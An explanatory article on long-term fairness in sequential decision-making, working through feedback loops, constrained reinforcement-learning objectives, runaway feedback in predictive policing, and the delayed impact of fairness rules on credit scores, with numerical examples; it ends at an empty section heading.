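# Long-term fairness in online reinforcement learning: how learning systems can deepen inequality over time, and how sequential objectives try to correct it

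## How decisions change the data and the people that later decisions depend on

Long-term fairness is a branch of machine learning research that studies how repeated decisions by automated systems affect social groups. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to screen applicants, and police departments to choose where officers patrol. Most fairness research compares how a system treats groups, such as men and women, in one round of decisions. Research on long-term fairness follows the groups through many rounds, because decisions in one round change the conditions of the next.

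Suppose a bank lends to members of two groups, A and B. Each year it scores applicants, lends to everyone above a cut-off score, and updates its scoring model with the new repayment records. If the model begins by underrating group B, the bank refuses many people in B who would have repaid. It does not find this out, because people without loans have no repayment records, so next year's model has little data to correct the error. The applicants also change. Someone who got a loan may have used it to pay for training and now earn more, or may have defaulted and now have a worse credit score. Some of the people the bank refused no longer bother to apply.

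A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data or the population it next learns from. The bank's refusals determine which repayment records exist, and its decisions also change the applicants themselves. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted their loops by the stage of decision-making that the decision affects. A loop through the data arises when an outcome becomes visible only after a positive decision. For example, employers learn about the skills of the people they hire, and police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Loops through people take more forms. A repaid loan raises a credit score, low admission rates discourage a group from applying, and a high interest rate for a supposedly risky borrower makes default more likely.

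The remedy depends on which kind of loop is at work. If the loop runs only through the data, group B itself does not change, and the bank can discover the truth about it by lending to some people it would otherwise refuse. If lending changes people, the bank also has to predict how its decisions will affect next year's applicants, even if it knows everything about this year's. Neither kind of loop is necessarily harmful, and Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce biases.

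### From fixed datasets to changing populations

Early work on fairness in machine learning mostly treated the population as fixed. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust a trained predictor so that it meets a fairness condition on a known distribution of groups, predictions and outcomes. Economists already had models in which decision-makers and populations respond to each other, such as Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 model of affirmative action. But machine learning researchers took up the problem in earnest only around 2018, when Lydia Liu and colleagues found that fairness rules for a single round of lending can leave the protected group worse off. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), uses "static fairness" for conditions that assume a constant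 environment.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, observe that researchers still commonly weigh accuracy against fairness on historical data, although each policy changes the population it is later applied to. In their mathematical model of lending, that trade-off can disappear after deployment. A policy that gives more weight to fairness can end up both cheaper for the bank and fairer than one that looked equally defensible on the historical data. One condition is that disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point are later less costly to the bank if it lends to them than if it refuses them.

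Historical data alone could not have revealed this. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that a credit dataset is a snapshot taken under one fixed acceptance rule, so it does not show how people would have responded to another. A live experiment would supply the missing information, but it would subject real borrowers to rules that the researchers expect to fail. That is why so much of the evidence in this field comes from simulation.

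### Lending as a sequence of decisions

A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into a decision. A policy is myopic if its designer chose it to do best in the current round and ignored its effect on later rounds. Even a policy that is updated often can be myopic. For example, a bank might use fresh records every January to pick the most profitable lending cut-off, without considering how this year's loans will change next year's applicants.

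Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program takes actions, observes the results and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time. According to *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), it suits problems such as hiring because it takes delayed consequences into account and does not need a complete description of the environment in advance. The program can learn in a simulator or from the results of live decisions. Online learning here means the latter, so the program's early mistakes affect real applicants.

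The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential decisions. Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, set it up at the level of the whole population. Let $X$ stand for a person's features, such as income and credit score, let $Y$ be 1 if the person would repay a loan and 0 if not, and let $G$ be the person's group. The state in round $t$ is the joint distribution of the three,

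$$s_t = \Pr(X, Y, G),$$

or in plainer terms a full table of what share of the population has each combination of features, outcome and group. The action $a_t$ is the selection rule for that round, for instance a cut-off of 620 for group A and 600 for group B. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number for how well the round went for the bank, such as its profit or its share of correct decisions. The dynamics $P$ give the probability of each possible next state, written $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t)$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of rounds that count. At this level the policy is one step removed from the applicant: its input is the state of the population, and its output is the selection rule that the bank then applies to individuals.

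Other researchers set up the problem differently. In the survey by Gohar and colleagues, for example, a state is an income level and the action is to accept or reject. Some also replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ below 1, and multiply a reward $k$ rounds away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a dollar of profit ten rounds from now counts for about 60 cents. With $\gamma = 0$, the learner is myopic, meaning it counts only the current round's reward.

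Real lending can violate the assumptions behind this framework. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and Yin and colleagues also assume that the learner observes the state fully. They acknowledge that real populations may depend on history and on variables outside the model. Palit and colleagues describe a group that gradually stops applying for loans after repeated refusals, where the bank cannot observe people's inclination to apply. If the group stops applying altogether, the bank receives no more data about it, and two policies can then look identical in the bank's records while leading to different levels of wealth. Palit and colleagues address this by letting the dynamics depend on the policy itself.

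### Four ways to measure a gap between groups

Researchers judge whether a policy is fair by comparing a rate across groups, and they call the measured gap in a round the disparity. Four rates recur in the literature. The notation $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that the bank approves an applicant. In an example with 100 applicants from each group, 60 in A would repay, and the bank approves 48 of them along with 8 of the 40 who would not. In B, 30 would repay, and the bank approves 24 of them along with 7 of the other 70.

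| Measure | Rate that must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$ | 56% | 31% |
| Equal opportunity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The equal-opportunity rate and $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$ | 80% and 20% | 80% and 10% |
| Qualification-rate parity | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid G=g)$ | 60% | 30% |

The bank meets equal opportunity, because people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. It fails the other three. It fails equalized odds because people who would default get loans twice as often in A as in B. The measured size of a failure also depends on the formula. Yin and colleagues square the gap and halve it, which turns the 25-point gap in approvals into about 0.03 and gives large gaps far more weight than small ones.

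Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out the ideal predictor. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly the 60 people in A and 30 in B who would repay, which violates demographic parity but satisfies both alternatives. This argument is sound for a single round, but it depends on treating the 60 and the 30 as given, and the question in long-term fairness is whether those numbers have to stay the same.

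The qualification rate is the share of a group that would succeed if selected. Its formula does not include the classifier's decision, $\hat{Y}$, so whichever applicants the bank approves, the rates remain 60 and 30 per cent in this round. A decision can affect the qualification rate only through the dynamics, by changing the state that the next round starts from. Qualification-rate parity is therefore a sensible goal only if qualification can change. *Unintended Selection* (2021) models qualification as changeable and traces the gap to unequal starting conditions in separate communities instead of inherent differences between groups.

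Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the people who receive a loan they cannot repay become able to repay by the next round, and that nobody else changes. Under the bank's present rule, the qualification rate rises to 61.6 per cent in A and 31.4 per cent in B. If the bank lent to everyone in B instead, B's rate would reach 44 per cent and the gap would shrink from 30 points to less than 18. The bank would also make 63 more bad loans this year, so no myopic policy would lend this way. But the result depends entirely on the assumed dynamics. If defaulting makes people less able to repay later, the same lending harms them, and in some of Yin and colleagues' simulated populations higher acceptance rates do lead to lower qualification rates.

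### Putting a price on unfairness

A long-term objective therefore has to balance reward against disparity across rounds. The common form is a constrained one: maximise the expected total reward, subject to a limit on unfairness. If $D(s_t, a_t)$ is the disparity in round $t$ and $C$ is the limit on its total, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D(s_t,a_t)\right] \le C.$$

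Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The disparity can be in decisions, such as approval rates, or in results, such as the average wealth of each group. Palit and colleagues stress that these two disparities can differ.

Algorithms rarely handle the limit directly. They fold it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu \ge 0$, which acts as a price per unit of excess disparity:

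$$L(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \nu\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D(s_t,a_t)\right] - C\right).$$

The learner alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight on disparity and adjusting that weight. It raises the weight if total disparity exceeds $C$ and lowers it, but never below zero, if total disparity is below $C$.

Suppose a learner scores each policy by its profit minus a penalty weight times the amount by which its total disparity exceeds a limit of 2. Over ten rounds, a profit-seeking policy earns 100 with a total disparity of 4, and a cautious policy earns 92 with a total disparity of 1.5. At a weight of zero, the learner prefers the profit-seeking policy. Each unit of weight lowers that policy's score by 2 and raises the cautious policy's score by 0.5, so the scores are equal at a weight of 3.2. Above that, the learner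 prefers the cautious policy, whose disparity is below the limit, and the weight starts to fall again. In theory, the best solution is to use the profit-seeking policy one time in five and the cautious policy otherwise, which meets the limit exactly on average and earns an average of 93.6.

Valdrighi and colleagues use a fixed weight instead. They minimise $(1-\lambda)$ times the bank's loss plus $\lambda$ times unfairness for many values of $\lambda$, so that the people affected can see the range of trade-offs and pick one. A fixed weight does not guarantee any particular level of fairness. With a multiplier, someone must first set the acceptable level, and the algorithm then searches for the multiplier value that enforces it.

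### Where to set the limit

The formula above limits the sum over all rounds. A designer could instead limit every round, so that $D(s_t,a_t) \le c$ for each $t$, or limit the state that the population finally reaches. This choice can change whether a policy is allowed. Suppose three banks each run for five rounds. The first has a steady gap of 10 percentage points, the second's gap narrows from 25 points to 15, 6, 3 and 1, and the third's widens from 2 points to 4, 8, 14 and 22. Each bank's gaps add up to 50, so all three meet a limit of 50 on the sum. Only the first meets a limit of 10 on every round, and only the second meets a limit of 5 on the final round.

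Limiting the gap between groups in every round protects the people who apply in that round, and an outsider can check the limit without predicting later rounds. However, it forbids temporary gaps even where they would help to remove a lasting one. A limit on the gap in qualification rates is also useless if those rates start out unequal, because every policy breaks it in round one. Fairness in each round also doesn't guarantee fairness later. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) identifies randomness and network effects as sources of long-term unfairness even when short-term decisions are fair and meritocratic.

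A limit on total disparity lets the learner accept more disparity now in exchange for less later, as Yin and colleagues intend. It also hides when the disparity occurs, as the example of the bank with the widening gap shows. Gohar and colleagues describe definitions that compare the groups' cumulative totals, under which five years of favouring A followed by five years of favouring B can count as perfectly fair. If the designer instead adds up the size of each year's gap, the two periods don't cancel out.

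A constraint on the final state fits the goal that *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls "fair outcomes in the limit". One version, which the survey by Gohar and colleagues calls K-step tier balancing, requires that after $K$ rounds the hidden factors behind people's qualifications be statistically independent of their group. Such a constraint does not help the people whom the bank wrongly refuses along the way. It also assumes that the population settles into a stable state. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) defines an equilibrium as a point from which a group's qualification rate no longer changes, and proves that at least one exists if the cut-offs and the dynamics vary continuously with the qualification rates. But the population may not reach an equilibrium. Even when there is only one, the rates can keep oscillating around it, in which case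 whether a policy meets the constraint depends on when it is checked.

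## Predictive policing: data that records where the police were sent

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that a police department can send patrols there. These records are incomplete because the department never learns about many of the crimes on streets it does not patrol, just as a bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. The department adds what its patrols find to the records it uses for the next forecast, and this loop can badly misallocate patrols even if nobody's behaviour changes.

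Police forces still use this kind of forecasting. *Policing and AI*, a page from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists hotspot prediction among current AI pilots and applications in UK policing. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) reports on a related system. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) calls predictive policing one of the most debated strategies. A current count of American users is harder to find. *FairSense* (2025) cites a National Institute of Justice survey in which over 70 per cent of agencies reported using predictive crime maps, but that figure is not current.

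Most of the research concerns PredPol, an American system whose developers published their algorithm. It divides a city into squares and predicts a crime rate for each square $r$ at time $t$:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the square's background rate. Each crime recorded there at an earlier time $t_i$ raises the rate by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at speed $\omega$. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers are not.

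### One officer and two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Call the districts North and South. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in North and each black ball for one in South. The urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, but the true crime rate is the same in both districts. Every day has three steps:

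1. **Draw.** The department picks a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The officer goes to North with probability 60 per cent.
2. **Observation.** The officer finds a crime with the same probability in either district, say 10 per cent. Nobody observes the other district.
3. **Update.** If the officer found a crime, the department adds a ball of that district's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

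These assumptions favor the software. The officer is equally good at finding crime in both districts and records it honestly, so the only fault is in the starting record.

When the officer does find a crime, North's share of the balls becomes 7/11 if the crime was in North and 6/11 if it was in South. The expected share is therefore

$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6.$$

The same thing happens at any later stage. With $n_R$ red balls out of $n$, the expected share after the next recorded crime is

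$$\frac{n_R}{n}\cdot\frac{n_R+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-n_R}{n}\cdot\frac{n_R}{n+1} = \frac{n_R}{n}.$$

So the expected share of patrols in North stays at 60 per cent, even after a million days, although the correct share is 50 per cent.

The 60 per cent is an average over many possible runs, and a city experiences only one. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that North's share in a single run settles at a random value drawn from the distribution Beta(6, 4), which has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. In roughly a quarter of runs South ends up with more patrols than North, and in about one run in twelve North gets more than 80 per cent. A larger starting record does not correct the error. With 600 red balls and 400 black ones, almost every run settles within a few points of 60 per cent. If the department ignored its records and chose a district by tossing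 a fair coin, its data would converge on equal crime rates.

### When one district has slightly more crime

Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in North and 11 per cent of the time in South. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would send about 52 per cent of them to South. They prove that the urn instead converges to sending every patrol to South, whatever mixture it started with.

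With 6 red and 4 black balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is 0.6 × 0.10, or 6 per cent, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × 0.11, or 4.4 per cent. Red balls make up 60 per cent of the urn but only 57.7 per cent of the expected additions, so their share tends to fall. The same happens with any mixture, because the ratio of red to black among the expected additions is always 10/11 of the ratio in the urn, and the red share can therefore settle only at 0 or 100 per cent.

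The theorem gives no timescale, and with such a small difference between the districts, the shift takes very long. If both colors grow at their average rates, the ratio of red to black balls falls only in inverse proportion to the eleventh root of the number of black balls. South's count would have to grow about 86-fold before patrols were evenly split, and more than a trillion-fold before North's share fell to a tenth. A department with a permanent record and nearly equal districts would in practice stay close to its starting split. But PredPol uses a limited window of recent data. If old records expire, the total stops growing and new records have as much influence as earlier ones did, so one district can come to receive nearly all the patrols much sooner.

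### Discounting the crimes that patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that adds another draw. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the second ball has the other district's colour. In the 6-and-4 urn, the chance of adding a red ball becomes 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.4, or 2.4 per cent, and the chance of adding a black one 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.6, or 2.64 per cent. The ratio is 10 to 11, the same as the ratio of the crime rates. If a district gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols find there. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

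The department can apply this filter to PredPol's input without changing the software, but it needs to know which incidents came from patrols and how likely each patrol was. The filter also wastes data. If patrols are split 60/40 between two areas with equal crime rates, it discards just over half of the incidents officers find.

Residents also report crimes, and they can do so wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose these reports match the true crime rates. If the two districts have equal crime, giving the reports any weight at all eventually moves the urn from 60 per cent to 50. If crime differs, North's long-run share of patrols is

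$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \kappa s},$$

where $s$ is North's true share of crime and $\kappa$ is the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted gap between the districts in patrol-found crime. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weight on reports and discoveries, $\kappa$ is 21 and South gets 53.6 per cent of patrols. That is close to the correct 52.4 and nothing like 100. The error grows as the gap in crime widens, which is when a department has most reason to want a forecast. To remove it, Ensign and colleagues filter only the patrol-found incidents, and count reports from the unvisited district at full weight.

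This argument depends mostly on crime being reported accurately, and the evidence that it is remains poor. If crime is equal but North's residents report it twice as often, the uncorrected urn settles at two-thirds of patrols in North. Filtering the patrol data cannot remove that bias. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites American survey research in which victims reported only 40 per cent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes, and non-White victims were less likely to report. Police conduct can also affect whether people report crime. Isaac cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reports do not track crime.

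### Dividing a whole force among districts

A real department places many officers at once. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for this case. Its fairness condition, modelled on equal opportunity, requires that a person who commits a crime face the same probability of arrest in every district, within a tolerance $\alpha$.

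In Elzayn and colleagues' main model, each officer can catch one offender, so $v$ officers in a district with $c$ crimes make $\min(v, c)$ arrests. If 20 officers make 12 arrests, the department knows that there were 12 crimes, but if they make 20, it knows only that there were at least 20. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, because of this gap in the data, an algorithm that guarantees a fair result for every possible pattern of crime has to send large numbers of officers to each district in turn. Otherwise it could miss rare days with very high crime.

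They avoid this by assuming that daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose only unknown is the average. Each round, the algorithm estimates every district's average, treating a count that equals the number of officers as a lower bound. It then computes the allocation that should catch the most offenders within the fairness limit. If that allocation would leave some district with no officers, the algorithm repeats the previous round's allocation so that it keeps getting data from every district. Unlike the method of Ensign and colleagues, which discards surplus observations, this one keeps every observation and models the missing data.

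Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm by drawing simulated days from Philadelphia's records of reported crime between 2006 and 2016, which cover 21 districts and average 564 incidents a day. With 500 officers and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the allocation converged well before the end of the 2,000 simulated days. With 400 officers, imposing fairness with a 4-point tolerance did not reduce arrests. But the test treats reported crime as the true level of crime and assumes that officers identify offenders perfectly. If officers instead stopped people at random, the same fairness condition would require spreading them in proportion to population, regardless of crime.

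### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate estimate of how common it is. To map drug use, they combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up.

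Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, which are largely non-white and poor, as in other areas. Estimated drug use was spread far more evenly. Lum and Isaac then generated a forecast for each day of 2011 and counted the squares it flagged. Under these forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

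That first exercise shows an algorithm reproducing a skewed record, but it contains no feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes recorded in each targeted square by 20 per cent and gave the enlarged record to the algorithm the next day. Predicted crime in the targeted squares then rose further above the rest of the city than it had without the increase. The original records and the algorithm are real, but the patrols, extra crimes and map of drug use are simulated.

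The map also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption on the grounds that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Lum adds that the feedback result does not depend on the map. This is right, but the result does depend on the assumed 20 per cent.

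Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the busiest region and 7 in a randomly chosen one, but estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Allocating patrols by recorded incidents would send 99 per cent of them to the busiest region, compared with 61 per cent if they were allocated by estimated use. In urn simulations that counted only crime found by patrols and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, the busiest region ended up with all the patrols. With the correction, its share appeared to converge on 61 per cent. They also ran PredPol itself 300 times for a simulated year. Its forecasts swung widely and missed the correct share. After filtering, they varied around that share but were still very noisy.

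### Runaway loops from random variation

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes simulations of predictive policing that used synthetic crimes. In one, two districts had the same true crime rate, but the first started with 20 per cent of patrols and the second with 80 per cent. When the simulation allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80. When it used predictions from naive Bayes, a simple machine learning classifier, all patrols were going to the second district after about 40 weeks.

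Naive Bayes produced a monopoly even when the districts started out equal. Each of the two districts ended up with the monopoly in five of the ten runs. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. FRA attributes the monopoly to the model overreacting to random variation, which then determines where the next data comes from.

FRA's second simulation used an earthquake-style model on a city of 25 cells. The true crime rate was the same in every cell, but the historical record showed 50 per cent more crime in five of them. After a simulated year, predicted crime had risen in those five cells and fallen elsewhere. Predictions also became too concentrated when the historical record was accurate and some cells really did have more crime. The system always sent most patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked cells, which was enough to distort later data. Correcting old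 records is therefore a weak remedy on its own. FRA had some success with regularisation, a mathematical restriction that prevents extreme predictions.

The speed of these loops depends on FRA's assumptions, including that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. FRA also had no human in the loop, and it cautions that real policing is much more complex.

### What happens outside the simulations

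PredPol defended itself by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company left drug offences out because officers can enforce the law selectively. This answers part of the criticism well, but it does not address unequal reporting. Victims report many car thefts themselves, and the urn model implies that accurate reports remove most of the runaway effect when crime rates are close.

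Officers can also ignore a forecast. *The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) studies how police negotiate the use of predictive software. Overriding the software weakens the feedback loop only if officers' judgement is less tied to past patrols than the records are, and human analysts often work from the same data.

A further objection is that patrols deter crime. If a patrol prevents more crimes than it uncovers, recorded crime falls where officers go and the loop corrects itself. The urn model leaves out deterrence, and so do Elzayn and colleagues, who say modelling it would be worthwhile. But deterrence would have to be strong to correct the loop. Under FRA's assumption about detection, even if a patrol halved crime, officers would still detect two and a half times as much of it.

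*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether PredPol is worse than the older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots. The study uses real crime records from Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018, to simulate 300 days of patrols and crime detection. Its eight settings vary the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents report anything. PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five.

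Both approaches concentrated patrols over time. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. In five of the eight settings, however, the racial gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used one month of data. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias depends on the city and its records, so the Oakland result may not hold in other cities.

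There is less evidence from actual deployments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer White residents. The analysis, done jointly with Gizmodo, covered more than 5.9 million predictions delivered to dozens of American agencies. One of them, the police department in Elgin, has stopped using the software, and its deputy chief likened the pattern to "policing bias-by-proxy". This disparity does not prove that a feedback loop caused it, because crime rates or reporting rates may also differ between the areas.

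In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when PredPol's algorithm chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. The Markup describes the trial as research by PredPol's own founders. The result suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could be equally biased if they relied on the same skewed records. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after the software has been in use for a long time. Testing for that would require repeated surveys of crime victims in the same neighbourhoods, starting before the department adopts the software.

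## Lending: how a fairness rule can lower the scores of the group it protects

In the policing models, patrols changed only the records. A loan can also raise or lower the borrower's credit score, so a rule that gives more loans to a disadvantaged group can move its average score in either direction. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when the average rises and when it falls.

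### One round of loans

The model has two groups, and here A is the disadvantaged one. Each applicant has a score $x$, and $p_j(x)$ is the share of group $j$ with that score. An applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score and is the same in both groups. The bank's policy $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that it lends to a member of group $j$ with score $x$.

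The bank earns $u_+$ on a repaid loan and takes a loss, the negative number $u_-$, on a default. The borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and changes by the negative number $c_-$ after a default. The expected results of a loan are therefore

$$u(x) = u_+\rho(x) + u_-(1-\rho(x)) \quad \text{for the bank,}$$

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\rho(x) + c_-(1-\rho(x)) \quad \text{for the borrower's score.}$$

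The delayed impact on a group is the change in its mean score,

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x p_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

People whom the bank refuses add nothing to this sum, because the model leaves their scores where they were.

The bank's expected profit and the borrower's expected change in score have different break-even points. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from applicants who are more than 80 per cent likely to repay. If a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points and repayment raises it by 75, a loan raises the expected score of anyone who is more than 67 per cent likely to repay. Applicants between 67 and 80 per cent would therefore gain, on average, from a loan that would lose the bank money. Below 67 per cent, both the bank and the borrower lose on average. A fairness rule pushes the bank to lend below its own break-even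 point in group A, and the effect on the group's scores depends on how far below that point it lends.

Liu and colleagues call the outcome improvement if $\Delta\mu_j$ is positive, stagnation if it is zero and active harm if it is negative. They also compare each policy with the one an unconstrained, profit-maximising bank would choose. A policy does relative harm if it leaves the group's mean score lower than profit maximisation would, even if the score still rises.

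The outcome curve plots $\Delta\mu_j$ against the share of the group that gets loans. For any given number of loans, both the bank and the group do best if the loans go to the people with the highest scores, so the bank lends from the top down. The slope of the curve at any point is $\Delta(x)$ for the next person in line. As long as $\Delta(x)$ never decreases as the score rises, the slope never increases as lending expands to lower scores, so the curve is concave. It rises while the next borrower stands to gain and falls once the next borrower stands to lose.

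### A worked example with three rules

Let $u_+ = 1$, $u_- = -4$, $c_+ = 75$ and $c_- = -150$. Of 1,000 applicants, 220 are from group A and 780 are from group B. Each applicant has one of three scores.

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's expected gain per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 60% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 20% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
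| 0.5 | 70% | 20% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Under **profit maximisation**, the bank lends only to people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, who are 10 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. Out of 100 members of A, ten get loans. Nine repay and gain 75 points each, and one defaults and loses 150. The total gain is 525 points, so A's mean score rises by 5.25 points.

**Demographic parity.** The bank must now lend to the same share of each group, and it looks for the most profitable share. Raising the common rate by one percentage point means 2.2 more loans in A and 7.8 more in B. Up to 10 per cent, every loan makes money. Between 10 and 30 per cent, each point loses 1.1 in A, where the next people in line have a 0.7 chance of repaying, but earns 3.9 in B. Between 30 and 60 per cent the bank has reached A's weakest applicants and loses 3.3 per point there, which is still less than the 3.9 it earns in B. After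 60 per cent it loses money in both groups, so it stops. A's mean score changes by

$$0.1(52.5) + 0.2(7.5) + 0.3(-37.5) = -4.5.$$

**Equal opportunity** requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. A bank that only maximises profit breaks this rule, because it reaches 9 of the 58 who would repay per 100 members of A (16 per cent) and 54 of the 78 per 100 members of B (69 per cent). If the bank also lends to everyone in A with a 0.7 chance of repaying, it reaches 23 of the 58, or 39.7 per cent. Raising the rate by another percentage point would cost the bank 3.8 in A, because half of its loans to the weakest applicants go to people who default and do not count towards the rate, and would earn it only 3.4 in B. The bank therefore sets the rate at 39.7 per cent in both groups, and A's mean score changes by 0.1 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 7.5, or +6.75.

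| Rule | Share of A with loans | Repaid and defaulted, per 100 members of A | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean | Bank's profit per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 10% | 9 and 1 | +5.25 | +31.5 | 245 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 38 and 22 | −4.5 | +31.5 | 124 |
| Equal opportunity | 30% | 23 and 7 | +6.75 | +18.0 | 123 |

A's outcome curve peaks at a lending rate of 30 per cent. At 34 per cent it falls back to the level it has under profit maximisation, and relative harm begins. At 48 per cent it crosses zero, and active harm begins. Demographic parity puts A's lending rate above 48 per cent, in the range of active harm.

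Equal opportunity appears to be the best rule for A, but the bank meets it partly by refusing good borrowers in B, which cuts B's lending rate from 60 to 34 per cent. The gap between the groups' mean scores widens under all three rules, by 26 points under profit maximisation, 36 under demographic parity and 11 under equal opportunity.

### How other numbers reverse the ranking

The size of group A alone can change which fairness rule is worse for it, because the smaller the group, the less it costs the bank to satisfy a rule by overlending to it. If A made up 30 per cent of applicants, bad loans to A would cost the bank more, so it would lend to only 30 per cent of A under either rule, and A's mean score would rise by 6.75 points. If A made up only 15 per cent, demographic parity would still lower A's mean score by 4.5 points, but equal opportunity would lower it by 6.1, because the bank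 would find it worthwhile to lend to 64 per cent of A in order to keep all its good borrowers in B.

With a different spread of scores, demographic parity can raise group A's mean score the most. In this example, A is still 22 per cent of applicants, but 40 per cent of its members have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 20 per cent a 0.7 chance and 40 per cent a 0.1 chance. Group B is split evenly between 0.9 and 0.7. Profit maximisation lends to a smaller share of A (40 per cent) than of B (50 per cent), but it reaches 67 per cent of A's future repayers and only 56 per cent of B's, because A's repayers are more concentrated in the 0.9 group. A is therefore the favoured group by the equal opportunity criterion, and the cheapest way for the bank to comply is to refuse some of A's best applicants. A's mean score rises by 21.75 points under demographic parity, 21 under profit maximisation and 17.7 under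 equal opportunity.

### When each rule helps or harms

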